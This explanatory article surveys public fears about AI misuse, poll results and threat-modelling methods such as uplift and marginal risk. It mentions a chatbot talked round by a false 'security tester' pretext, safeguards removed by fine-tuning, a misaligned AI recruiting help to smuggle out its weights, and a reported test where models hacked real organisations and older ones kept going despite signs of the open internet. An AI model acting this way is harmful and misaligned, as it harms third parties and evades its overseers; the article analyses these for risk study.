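# Public Fears That Malicious Actors Will Use or Build AI for Destruction

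## What do people fear when they fear AI in the wrong hands?

Some people worry that artificial intelligence (AI) will one day turn on humanity. Others worry more that malicious actors, meaning people, groups or states that intend harm, will use AI for destruction. They fear both that these actors will do harm with existing AI systems and that they will build harmful systems of their own.

*What 81,000 people want from AI* gives an idea of the range of these fears. Anthropic, the company behind the AI system Claude, had Claude interview 80,508 of its users about their hopes and concerns and then sort the answers. The "malicious use" category included scams, fraud, cyberattacks, bioweapons and autonomous military applications. About 13% of respondents raised a concern of this kind, roughly twice the share who raised existential risk, the possibility that AI escapes human control or wipes people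 out. Claude's users are not a representative sample of the public, so the list of fears is more useful than the percentages. One respondent in the United Kingdom said, "Right now a human has to sit and decide to harm someone else," and predicted that people would do more harm, and sleep better, once that step was gone.

One part of the fear is that someone will use an existing AI to cause harm, without having to build one. Suppose a water company fires a technician, who now has a grudge but little skill at hacking. He pays for an ordinary AI chatbot, tells it that he tests security for a living, and keeps asking for help until he can get into the company's network and shut off the pumps.

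Suppose an extremist group has one gifted programmer. She downloads a free AI model, trains it until it no longer refuses any request, and sets it to attack hospital computers day and night from rented machines. No AI company can cut off her access, because she is running her own copy of the model.

The programmer altered a model that somebody else had made, which is "building" AI only in a loose sense. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. A person who fears that terrorists will "build AI" may be picturing either, but the two require very different resources.

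### Models, weights and safeguards

An AI model is a program that learns patterns from very many examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections inside it, whenever the model makes a mistake. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier models.

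The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, so outsiders like the technician can use the model only through the developer's service. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. The extremists' programmer modified her model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further to change how it behaves.

Either sort of model can drive an AI agent, a system that acts in the world with limited human oversight. A plain chatbot answers the technician's questions but leaves him to do the work, while an agent can take a goal, run programs, read the results and try again. Agents matter to this fear because a malicious actor may lack labour as well as knowledge.

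*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a safety plan from Google DeepMind, describes several layers of safeguards against misuse. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Monitoring software looks for signs that a user is seeking a dangerous ability, and the developer can restrict people who trigger it often, or limit the ability to vetted customers. Security measures protect the model's weights from theft. Deleting the dangerous ability from the model would be better still, but Shah and colleagues found that this remained technically elusive.

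Most of these layers work only while the developer runs the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. Such a model's safeguards are also easier to remove, and people can run it where no one is monitoring.

### Misuse, misalignment, accident and slow harm

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. Misalignment is an AI system pursuing aims that its developers and users did not intend. The two need different defences, which is why Shah and colleagues sort dangers by who, if anyone, has bad intent.

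In misuse, the adversary is the user, such as a hacker who uses an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the adversary is the AI system itself. For example, it might give its human overseers confident, persuasive answers that it "knows" are wrong. "Knows" is meant broadly here and includes even an "instinctive" bias that a model picked up in training. In an accident, there is no adversary. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line and burn it out, unaware that the line needed maintenance.

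Gradual social harm also has no adversary, and often no single mistake causes it. It arises from how many people, organisations and AI systems interact, so correcting any one of them would not have prevented it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a related group of "systemic" risks, which includes falling demand for early-career workers in some occupations and weakened critical thinking in people who rely on AI tools.

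The DeepMind definition of misuse requires the user to act against the developer's intent. It therefore covers the sacked technician but not a malicious actor who is also the developer, such as a government that trains its own model to attack a neighbour's hospitals. Half of the public's fear concerns people who build harmful systems, so the wider definition, deliberate harm by whoever made or used the system, is better here.

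The categories can also overlap. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned AI system that recruits a malicious actor to help it smuggle out its own weights, which would be both misuse and misalignment.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that preventing misalignment and preventing misuse are in tension, because an AI system that reliably does what people want is also more useful to people who want something terrible. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although an approach without this side effect is possible in principle. The risk depends largely on whose wishes the system follows. A model that simply serves its user will also serve a malicious one. If it instead keeps to its developer's rules when the user objects, it will put up some resistance, though someone could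 remove those rules by fine-tuning.

### Three cases on the boundary

ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models broke into three outside organisations while another company, Irregular, was testing their capabilities. The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to find secret information on another network. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the models did have internet access, and they treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise.

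Nobody meant to harm those organisations, so this was not misuse, and most of it looks like an accident. But the older models carried on after finding evidence that they were on the open internet, whereas the newest model involved stopped. Carrying on despite that evidence is a step towards misalignment. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, though it was judging its own product. If a criminal had given the same models the same task with a real target in mind, it would have been misuse and would have required the same skill.

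Government surveillance that uses AI lawfully but oppressively is harder to classify. Its legality does not help much, because an oppressive government writes its own laws. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), an early report on the subject, counts as malicious any practice "intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups, or a society", and includes surveillance, profiling and repression by states. By that definition, officials who track dissidents in order to silence them are misusing AI, even if the law allows it. By contrast, a city that installs cameras to manage traffic, and finds years later that people have stopped going to demonstrations, has caused a gradual social harm. Ordinary usage is less settled. Anthropic coded surveillance separately from malicious use in its interviews, so someone who feared the secret police would not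 have counted among the 13% on that ground alone.

Armies that use AI to choose targets are the hardest case to classify. Read literally, the definition of misuse covers all of them, since armies mean to do harm. Yet few people would call a country malicious for defending itself against an invasion. Whether the label fits depends on a judgement about the war, which no definition of AI misuse can supply. Particular incidents are easier to classify. A commander who uses the system to target civilians is misusing it. If the system mistakes a wedding party for a military convoy, that is an accident, however terrible. Two armies' automated weapons might also escalate a conflict beyond control when neither government wanted that. Brundage and colleagues took this danger seriously but left it out of their report because it needs no malicious actor.

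### Who the malicious actors are

States are the best equipped of the actors people fear. They already employ trained hackers and weapons scientists, and a rich state can afford to train a model from scratch. AI mainly gives them speed and reach. Criminal groups want money and will use AI where it makes an attack cheaper or brings in more victims. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that both criminals and state-associated attackers are using general-purpose AI in their operations.

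Extremist groups want to kill or frighten people for a cause, and they improvise with what they can buy. Brundage and colleagues give the example of the Islamic State, which by 2018 was already launching aerial attacks with cheap hobby drones. Lone individuals have the fewest resources, and people fear that AI will give them the expertise and manpower that would-be killers have usually lacked until now.

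Brundage and colleagues explain this with the example of phishing, in which a message tricks its reader into giving away money or a password. Spear phishing uses a message written for a particular victim. It works better, but the attacker first has to research the victim's friends and colleagues, so attackers must choose between sending many crude messages and a few good ones. If software does the research, they can send many good ones. More people can then carry out the attack, each can do it more often, and victims who were once too poor to be worth the effort become targets.

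Their other reason is that they expect some people to attempt killings with an autonomous weapon that they would not attempt in person, because the killer does not have to be at the scene or look at the victim, and is harder to trace. The British respondent made the same point to Anthropic's interviewer some years later. This is psychologically plausible, but the evidence they give is indirect. They note that even military drone operators, who are far away but still watch their targets, frequently develop post-traumatic stress.

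### The idea in 2018 and 2019

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. Its 26 authors came from universities, think tanks, campaign groups and companies, and included Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now the head of Anthropic. Most work on AI and society at the time dealt with unintended harm, such as biased algorithms. Brundage and colleagues surveyed deliberate harm and divided it into three domains.

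Digital security covers attacks on computers and the people who use them, including automated hacking and voice faking. Physical security covers attacks with drones, robots and hijacked vehicles. In one scenario, a cleaning robot with a bomb inside enters a ministry among the ministry's own robots of the same brand. It sweeps the corridors until it recognises the finance minister's face, then explodes beside her. Political security covers surveillance, targeted propaganda and manipulated video.

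They also stressed that AI is dual-use, meaning it can be used for both legitimate and harmful purposes. A program that finds software flaws can help an engineer repair them or a thief exploit them, and a drone that delivers parcels is not very different from one that delivers explosives. Researchers therefore cannot keep AI out of the wrong hands just by not inventing harmful things.

The report is now dated. It considered only technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years, a period that ended in 2023, and it has no separate domain for biological weapons, which have since become a central worry.

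A year later, the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, published an early survey of public opinion, *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Zhang and Dafoe. Dafoe had also helped write the 2018 report. The institute's Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI) used the polling firm YouGov to ask 2,000 Americans about 13 problems that AI might cause. Each respondent saw five of the problems and judged how likely each was to affect large numbers of people in the United States within ten years.

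In GovAI's *Appendix B*, respondents rated AI cyberattacks and surveillance as likelier problems than misalignment, but rated autonomous weapons as less likely, even though the survey described them as easy for terrorists to deploy. Some 56% put the chance of AI cyberattacks having such an effect above 60%, and slightly more said so of AI-assisted surveillance, compared with 46% for AI systems that act against human values and 38% for autonomous weapons. Part of the gap between cyberattacks and misalignment may come from the wording. Respondents read that computer scientists had shown AI could launch effective cyberattacks, while AI acting against human values was described only as "one potential fear". The differences nearly disappeared when respondents were asked how important it was to manage each problem. For cyberattacks, 62% said it was very important, and between 56% and 59% said the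 same of each of the other three.

GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI* reports that respondents placed AI among the less likely and less damaging of 15 global risks, although 82% agreed that AI or robots need careful management. Only 28% thought it more than 60% likely that AI would do widespread harm within ten years, compared with 50% for large-scale terrorist attacks and 62% for large-scale cyberattacks. The question about AI covered both "intended or unintended consequences", so we can't tell how many respondents were thinking of terrorists and how many of malfunctions.

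## How many people hold this fear, and how strongly?

More Americans worry about people using AI to do harm than about AI doing harm by itself. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, asked US adults which concerned them more. In the poll, 52% chose AI "being used by humans to do harm to humanity", 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm, and 12% had no opinion. Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity.

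The poll followed a series of warnings about rogue AI agents. If those warnings affected the answers at all, they probably pushed people towards the second option and so narrowed the lead for human misuse. About 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Since 52% put human misuse first, at least a quarter of adults must have done so while also having that concern.

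The question shows which worry is bigger, but not how big either one is. Someone who hardly ever thinks about AI could still choose "humans." Those who chose it may also have had different actors in mind, such as terrorists, foreign governments, or the heads of AI companies. The last is plausible because 74% of those polled had little or no trust in the leaders of such companies. The poll covered only adults in one country.

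The first results of the *Anthropic Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026), a much larger survey, show the same order. YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Respondents selected the harms that concerned them personally from a list of 20 possible harms from AI, then rated how worried they were. They selected criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue".

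Anthropic's summary gives no percentages for those four fears, but its other figures set limits on them. Only three harms worried a majority: job loss (64%), a dependence on AI that leaves people unable to think for themselves (56%), and misinformation (52%). Every harm on the list worried at least a quarter of respondents. Criminal use and terrorism must therefore each have worried between 25% and 50% of Americans, so their lead over rogue AI is at most about 25 points and may be much smaller.

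YouGov drew the respondents from people who had signed up to answer surveys online, so the survey misses Americans who are offline. It weighted the answers, counting some people more heavily so that the sample matches the population in age, gender, education and race. People who avoid the internet may feel differently about AI, and weighting can't correct for that. Anthropic, which sells AI, chose which figures to publish.

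A third piece of evidence is Anthropic's interviews with Claude users, who raised malicious use about twice as often as existential risk. They had to think of the danger themselves rather than pick it from a list. But the interviewer asked whether AI could be *developed* in ways that went against their values, which invites complaints about AI companies more than about criminals. It also asked this after several questions about their hopes, which Anthropic acknowledges may have led them to dwell on the positive.

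In all of these studies, more people worried about misuse than about rogue AI. Because the studies have different weaknesses, that ranking seems fairly reliable, at least for the United States. The size of the fear is much harder to establish.

### How the question changes the answer

*Americans are concerned about AI-enabled cyberattacks* reports that 85% of US adults were concerned about cyberattacks using AI. For this survey, the polling company Verasight named the threat to 1,509 people in July and August 2025 and asked how concerned they were.

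Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, from the same year, began with a more general question. Pew asked adults to rate the risks of AI for society, and 57% rated them high or very high. When Pew asked those people to give their main reason in their own words, only 11% of them, or about 6% of all adults, mentioned crime or other nefarious uses.

The 85% and 6% figures can both be right, because the polls count different people.

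Verasight gave respondents three levels of concern about AI cyberattacks to choose from, but only one option for no concern. It found that 31.8% were extremely concerned, 26.2% very concerned and 27.2% somewhat concerned, while 8.6% were not concerned at all and 6.2% did not know the topic. The 85% who expressed some concern would include anyone who had never thought about AI cyberattacks but found the idea a little unsettling when a pollster mentioned it. Without the "somewhat concerned" group, the figure drops to 58%.

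Pew's 6% includes only people who rated AI's risks as high and, without prompting, gave misuse as their main reason. A mother who is extremely worried about hackers, but slightly more worried that her children will stop thinking for themselves, would count in Verasight's 85% but not in Pew's 6%.

The *Anthropic Public Record* falls between these two. It named the threats, as Verasight did, but respondents had to pick them from a list of 20, so people with only a faint worry could pass over them. Fewer than half were worried about criminal use, even though Anthropic counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried". The format probably explains much of the difference from Verasight's 85%, though part of it may arise because Verasight asked about cyberattacks rather than criminal use.

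Wording matters in open questions as well. In a survey described in its *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), the American polling company Civiqs asked, "In what ways do you think Artificial Intelligence is unsafe?" With the help of AI, it sorted 4,565 typed answers by the one concern each respondent expressed most strongly, and its staff reviewed the results.

Malicious use came second at 14%, behind misinformation and mistakes at 21%. Job losses and other economic effects came in at 9%, although job loss was the most common fear in Anthropic's list. The word "unsafe" probably explains the difference. A translator who loses her job to AI has been harmed, but she might not call that a safety problem, whereas a scam or a hacked bank account clearly is one. So whether Americans fear misuse more than unemployment depends partly on whether the pollster asks about harms or about safety.

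Civiqs's 14% is more than twice Pew's 6%, but the two figures are shares of different groups. Pew's is a share of all adults, including those who thought AI's risks were low. Civiqs left out the small group who saw no danger or were unsure, and it assumed in its question that AI was unsafe in some way.

Pew's results contain an apparent exception to the ranking of misuse above rogue AI, but it may not be a real one. Among people who rated AI's risks high, 17% gave a reason to do with controlling AI, compared with 11% who named nefarious use. But the man Pew quotes to illustrate the control category complained that society would be too slow to regulate AI, which is a different worry from AI escaping control. Civiqs counted the two separately, with 12% under a lack of control and regulation and 8% under AI becoming autonomous, the category for people who mentioned the *Terminator* films. If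 Pew's 17% splits in roughly the same proportions, which is a guess, about 7% had runaway AI in mind, fewer than the 11% for nefarious use.

Most Americans are troubled by the danger of AI misuse when somebody mentions it, but about one in sixteen thinks of misuse first when considering what AI might do to society. The most useful figure for the strength of the fear may be the 31.8% in Verasight's poll who call themselves "extremely concerned", because people who choose that answer are less likely to be just agreeing with the pollster.

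### Scams, cyberattacks, weapons and foreign enemies

When people describe the fear in their own words, they talk mostly about deception. A typical answer in the malicious use category was that AI "can be used to deceive people and scam them". According to Civiqs, others worried about hackers, thieves, and governments and political groups that spread propaganda. Pew Research Center quotes a man in his forties who feared that criminals would fake people's voices and likenesses, steal their identities and frame them. None of the answers that the two organisations printed under these headings mentions a biological weapon or a power grid, but they printed only a handful out of thousands.

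None of these surveys measured the fear of scams alone. The closest figure is another 8% in the Civiqs survey, for deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), impersonation and identity fraud. Adding the 14% for malicious use gives 22%, nearly three times the share for autonomous AI. This total slightly overstates fear of misuse, because some people in the deepfake group only disliked not knowing whether a video was real.

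Misinformation raises a similar difficulty. In Anthropic's interviews, 13.6% of Claude users raised concerns in the "misinformation" category, which included deepfakes and "propaganda at scale". Propaganda is deliberate, so fear of it is a fear of misuse. The Civiqs category of nearly the same name was mainly about chatbots that get things wrong, which is not misuse. A headline figure for "misinformation" can include either fear or both, so surveys that list misinformation separately understate how many people fear malicious actors.

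Cyberattacks rank high whenever pollsters ask about them by name, as in Verasight's poll and GovAI's 2018 survey. Terrorism seems to worry fewer people than ordinary crime does. The *Anthropic Public Record* lists criminal use and surveillance among the most common fears, along with job loss, dependency and misinformation, but not terrorism.

The best figure for fear of foreign attack comes from an advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation. MacKenzie's *Poll*, an announcement from the group, reports that 76% of registered voters thought it very or somewhat likely that foreign actors would use AI to harm the United States. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed more than 2,000 voters for the group between 13 and 15 February. The announcement does not give the year, but it refers to the Trump administration's record on AI so far, so the year is either 2025 or 2026.

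The 76% is the share of voters who expect harm, which may differ from the share who fear it. A voter might be sure that Russia will post fake videos and not worry about it. In the question, "harm" covers both those videos and an attack on the electricity supply. The group also campaigns for stronger protection against AI threats to national security, so it had a reason to publicise a high number.

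Each year, Chapman University asks Americans how afraid they are of a long list of things, from corrupt officials to the seasonal flu. Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) reports that fears about AI entered the top ten for the first time in 2026. "AI harming the political process" ranked third and "AI hurting the economy" seventh, both ahead of cyberterrorism.

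Neither of those items is clearly about misuse. AI could harm politics because someone floods an election with fake recordings, or because chatbots unintentionally mislead voters. The items on terrorism and biological warfare describe malicious acts but do not mention AI. The survey therefore shows how much people fear attacks that AI might make easier, but not how many people fear that terrorists will use AI.

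The table below gives the percentage of Americans who were afraid or very afraid of each item. The earlier figures come from Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 10* (2024) and *The Chapman Survey of American Fears Wave 11 High to Low* (2025). The 2026 figures come from Karapaia's *アメリカ人が恐れるものトップ10、AIへの不安が初めてランクイン* (2026), a Japanese article on the university's announcement. Cyberterrorism was not in the 2026 top ten, so its figure was at most 47.3%, the percentage for tenth place.

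| Fear | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt government officials | 65.2 | 69.1 | 61.1 |
| US involvement in another world war | 55.0 | 55.3 | 58.0 |
| AI harming politics | not in top ten | not in top ten | 51.9 |
| A loved one becoming seriously ill | 58.4 | 58.9 | 51.8 |
| AI hurting the economy | not in top ten | not in top ten | 49.7 |
| Biological warfare | 52.5 | 52.3 | 48.2 |
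| Terrorist attack | 52.7 | 49.9 | 47.3 |
| Cyberterrorism | 58.3 | 55.9 | 47.3 or less |

Fear of all three kinds of attack fell between 2024 and 2026. Fear of a loved one's illness also fell, by about seven points in the last year alone, and AI can hardly have caused that. The declines seem to reflect a more general change, either in the public mood or in the sample, rather than growing complacency about the harms that worry AI researchers. AI is in the top ten partly because of this change, since several older fears dropped to its level.

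Tangermann (2026) makes far too much of the ranking in *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI Than a Loved One Getting Cancer*. The two fears differ by a tenth of a percentage point, 51.9% against 51.8%, in a survey of 1,221 people, and chance alone can easily move a result by two or three points in a sample that size. The survey also asked about serious illness in general, not cancer specifically. Tangermann does quote Ashley Wendell Kranjac, a sociologist at Chapman, who warned that the top ten does not give a full picture.

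Chapman University's 2025 survey found that 49.2% of Americans were afraid of AI replacing people in the workforce. About as many feared terrorist attacks, and clearly more feared cyberterrorism. Yet when Anthropic asked about harms *from AI* a few months later, job loss came far ahead of terrorism and crime. One plausible reading is that Americans are as afraid of attacks as they are of losing work to AI, but fewer of them connect the attacks with AI.

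### Differences between groups and countries

Fear differs most clearly between people who use AI a lot and people who don't. In late 2025, about 6% of Americans used AI every day both at work and in their personal lives. According to Anthropic, this group was less worried than the general public about every harm on its list, including criminal use and terrorism. In Chapman's 2026 survey, 46% of people who used AI at least weekly were afraid of its effect on politics, compared with 55% of those who never used it.

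It isn't clear why people who use AI are less afraid of it. Using AI may calm people, or calmer people may be more likely to use it. Karapaia reports that Seth Benzell, who studies the economics of AI at Chapman, thinks fear may decline as more people take up the technology. That follows only if using AI reduces fear, and the little evidence available is against his prediction. In the Civiqs data, the share of Americans who had used a chatbot rose by two points between April and August 2025, while the share who thought AI was a bad thing rose from 40% to 44%.

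Familiarity with AI may also do little to reduce this particular fear. An office worker who uses a chatbot every day learns how often it makes mistakes and whether it could do her job, but little about what a criminal could do with it.

Survey results on political differences are mixed. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats thought the risks of AI were very serious in September 2026, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. Yet less than a year earlier, Anthropic had found little difference between the parties on most questions, and Civiqs found in mid-2025 that large majorities of both parties did not trust AI to be safe.

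Opinion may have become more partisan between the polls, but the questions also differ. Anthropic noticed that where Americans disagreed, they mostly disagreed about intensity, which is what the "very serious" figure measures. A Republican who thinks the risks are "somewhat serious" would look quite unlike a Democrat on that measure but much like one in the other poll. None of these figures is about misuse in particular, so they can't show whether Democrats are also more afraid of malicious actors.

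In the Civiqs survey, more women (70%) than men (61%) did not trust AI to be safe, and answers hardly differed between age groups. This question, too, was about AI in general.

There is even less evidence from outside the United States. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a study of 37 countries by Microsoft and the polling company Gallup. The United States, Egypt and Palestine were the only countries where people's negative feelings about AI outweighed their positive ones. Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, said that Britain, Canada, the Netherlands, Ireland, New Zealand and Malta also ranked near the top for worry.

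Diego-Rosell suggested that people who live with a lot of stress may carry some of it over into their feelings about AI. If so, part of the fear of AI that these surveys record is fear of something else, such as war. The study measured emotions and trust in general, so it doesn't show whether an anxious person in Cairo or Toronto is thinking of hackers, unemployment or rogue machines.

Britain has the same gap. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports growing concern in September 2026, after a week of warnings about the technology, but this finding is about AI's overall impact, not malicious actors.

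Anthropic's interviews come closer, because they covered 159 countries and sorted people's worries by type. In Western Europe, 17% of Claude users raised surveillance and privacy, compared with 7% in East Asia. Some of them were probably thinking of governments that spy on their critics, which counts as misuse, and others of advertisers. Users in Africa, South and Southeast Asia, and Latin America had fewer concerns overall, and those they had were more often about unreliable answers and jobs. For someone struggling to make a living, an AI-assisted terrorist attack may seem a remote worry. But Claude users in poorer countries are probably even less typical of their neighbours than those in rich ones, so these differences are only weak evidence about the wider public.

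### Is the fear growing?

General attitudes to AI have become more negative, but it doesn't follow that more people fear misuse. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports on a Pew survey of 5,273 US adults in October. A larger share than before thought AI was moving too fast, and young adults in particular had become more worried about its effects on the environment and education. Concerns such as data centres' water use and pupils using chatbots to write their essays are real, but they don't involve malicious actors. The Quinnipiac University Poll, meanwhile, found little change between March and September 2026 in the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which was 53% in September.

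MITRE's *Harris AI Poll* tracked the fear of misuse by asking the same question in 2021 and 2022. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, and the Harris polling company asked about 2,000 people each year about AI "being used for malicious intent". Concern was slightly lower in 2022, but ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year, so the results are weak evidence of opinion now.

Later polls can't be combined with earlier ones to show a trend. GovAI asked how likely AI cyberattacks were, while Verasight asked how concerned people were about them. Someone can think an attack is likely without being very concerned about it, or the reverse. These surveys don't establish that the fear has grown since 2018, though it may well have.

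The polls also don't ask whether people worry that malicious actors will build harmful AI systems of their own. Quinnipiac asked about humans using AI, Verasight about cyberattacks with AI, and Morning Consult about foreign actors who use it. Someone who imagines terrorists training their own model would agree with all three, as would someone who imagines them typing questions into ChatGPT, so the results don't separate the two fears. Anthropic's interviewer did ask about how AI might be developed, but the answers about malicious actors all went into a single category.

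Most people may well have never distinguished between malicious actors using AI and building it. A pollster could find out by asking separately about a group that tricks an existing chatbot into helping, a group that removes the safeguards from a free model, and a group that trains a model from scratch. The same answer to all three would suggest that people fear the malicious actor but have no firm idea of how he would get the AI.

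## How does a fear become a threat model that can be tested?

Nobody can test the fear that "terrorists could get hold of AI", because it doesn't specify which terrorists, which AI or what they would do with it. A threat model fills in these details as a chain from an actor, through a capability and the steps of an attack, to a harm. Other people can then check each link, and if a link the attack depends on is false, that attack won't work.

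### Building a threat model

Take the sacked technician who wants a chatbot's help to shut off his old employer's pumps.

The model starts with who the attacker is and what he wants. A fired technician who works alone, has little money and wants revenge on one company might be satisfied with a day of chaos, while an extremist group might want to cut off the water for a month. Intent also limits how many attacks to expect. Companies fire many technicians and hardly any of them become attackers, so a model that treats every one as an attacker will greatly exaggerate the danger.

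He then needs access to an AI model. He uses a closed one, so he has to keep getting past its developer's safeguards, while the extremists' programmer avoids this by having her own copy of an open-weight model.

The capability has to be specific enough to test. Testers can use a mock network to score whether an AI can get a person with no security training into a mid-sized company's network within a week, whereas "good at hacking" is too vague to test.

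The attack has several steps. The technician has to get into the office network, move from there to the machines that control the pumps, work out which commands to give, and stay unnoticed until he has given them. AI may help a lot with one step and hardly at all with another. The technician also already knows the pumps, so an experiment that gave the same chatbot to people who don't could underestimate him.

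Some obstacles remain no matter how good the chatbot is. The company may have kept its pump controls off any network he can reach, and its engineers may be able to restart the pumps by hand. He may also lose his nerve when he realizes the police will first investigate people the company has fired.

The last part is the scale of the harm. Here, a town might lose running water for a day, which would be expensive and frightening, and dangerous for a few hospital patients. That is far less severe than the catastrophes that AI companies write their safety policies for.

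A critic can now dispute a particular claim instead of the whole fear. The company can check whether its pumps are reachable, and testers can check whether the chatbot is any good at the second step. But refuting a threat model rules out only one route to the harm, and analysts can model only the attacks they have thought of. If the pumps are out of reach, the technician might attack the company's billing system instead.

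### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much better someone performs a task with AI than with the other tools available, such as the internet. In an invented example, 10 out of 100 novices complete a laboratory task with the internet alone, and 15 out of 100 complete it when they also have AI. The uplift is five percentage points, or a 50% improvement, and the second figure sounds much more alarming.

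Marginal risk is the risk that an AI system adds to what malicious actors could already do without it. It can differ from uplift. If a chatbot turns the technician into an excellent hacker but the pumps aren't connected to any network, the uplift is large but the marginal risk of that attack is zero. By contrast, a professional con artist already lies very well, so AI barely improves his messages, but it adds a lot of risk by letting him send ten times as many.

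Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, designed a framework for estimating the marginal risk of open-weight models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, lists its six steps. Applied to the programmer who wants to attack hospitals with a downloaded model, they go roughly like this:

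1. Specify the threat model: who attacks which hospitals, and how.
2. Estimate the existing risk, because criminals can attack hospitals without open-weight models.
3. Examine the existing defences, such as backups and security staff.
4. Present evidence of the marginal risk, meaning what the downloaded model adds to the first three.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the added risk. If hospitals can use the same model to find and repair their own flaws, the extra danger may not last.
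6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

Kapoor and colleagues used the framework to explain why people disagreed so much about open-weight models. Earlier studies had covered different steps and made different assumptions. For example, one person points out that dangerous information is already on the internet, which is a claim about existing risk, and another replies that anyone can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, which is a claim about access. Both can be right without showing how large the marginal risk is. For dangers such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, Kapoor and colleagues found that the research available in early 2024 was insufficient to determine the marginal risk. Models have improved greatly since then, so that finding no longer describes the current evidence, but the six steps can still be used to analyze a threat.

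The answer also depends on what "without it" means. The proceedings describe an earlier policy brief, by several of the same researchers, that allowed an open-weight model to be compared with either closed models or existing technology. If a closed model would help the programmer just as much, and she could easily get around its safeguards, the open-weight model adds almost nothing by the first comparison. It may still add a great deal compared with a search engine.

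### Putting numbers into the model

A simple formula combines the parts of a threat model:

*expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success*

Marginal risk is the value of this formula with AI minus its value without AI. All the numbers in the two examples below are invented to show how the formula behaves, not to estimate any real danger.

Suppose that, without AI, malicious actors make 20 attempts a year to use a mass-casualty weapon. Each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and a success kills 10,000 people. The expected harm is 20 × 0.001 × 10,000, or 200 deaths a year. Now suppose that AI doubles the number of attempts to 40 and triples the chance of success to 0.3%. The expected harm rises to 1,200 deaths a year, so the marginal risk from AI is 1,000 deaths a year.

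The figures of 200 and 1,200 deaths a year are long-run averages. A successful attack would happen about once every 50 years without AI and about once every eight years with it, so most years would have none in either case. This makes the threat very hard to test by waiting to see what happens. If each attempt is independent of the others, the chance of a decade with no successful attack is 82% without AI and 30% with it. A quiet decade would therefore be only weak evidence that AI had not raised the risk this much, and a single terrible attack would not prove that it had.

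The result depends heavily on the chance of success, which nobody can observe directly. If that chance is 0.01% at the start instead of 0.1%, every answer shrinks tenfold. One way to estimate it is to break the attack into steps. Suppose there are five, and each has a one-in-four chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have. The chance that all five succeed is 0.25 to the fifth power, or about 0.1%.

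AI that raises the chance of success at one of those five steps from 25% to 75% triples the overall chance to about 0.3%. Even AI that makes the step certain can't raise the overall chance above about 0.4%, because the other four are as hard as before. But if AI raises the chance at all five steps to 50%, the overall chance rises to about 3%, so modest help with every step is far more dangerous here than perfect help with one. A high score on a single task, such as answering questions about viruses, is therefore weak evidence of danger until someone has also examined the other steps.

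The harm per success matters just as much, and an average can hide the worst case. Suppose one success in a hundred starts an epidemic that kills ten million people, while the others kill 10,000 each as before. The average harm per success is then about 110,000 deaths, and expected deaths without AI rise from 200 a year to about 2,200. The epidemic accounts for nearly all of that total, although it would almost never happen.

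Suppose that, without AI, fraudsters make 1 million attempts a year, 1% succeed, and each success costs the victim $1,000. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 10 million and the success rate to 1.5%, the expected loss rises to $150 million. The marginal risk from AI is the difference, $140 million a year.

Most of this increase comes from volume. Ten times as many attempts at the same success rate would bring the loss to $100 million, while the better success rate alone would bring it to only $15 million. An experiment that measured only how persuasive AI-written scams are would miss the main effect. A better test would measure how much labour each attempt takes and whether fraudsters are making more attempts.

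The harm per success may not stay at $1,000 either. If cheap automation makes it worthwhile to cheat poorer people, as Brundage and colleagues expected, the average loss could fall while more people lose money. At an average of $500, the total would be $75 million. The formula counts only dollars, so this total doesn't reflect that losing $500 can hurt a poor family more than losing $1,000 hurts a rich one.

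Fraud is much easier to check against experience. The example implies 10,000 successful frauds a year without AI and 150,000 with it. Many victims never report a fraud, and criminals might have made more attempts for some other reason, but banks and police would find a change of that size hard to miss. For the weapon, the outcome is too rare to count, so analysts have to test the parts of the model instead.

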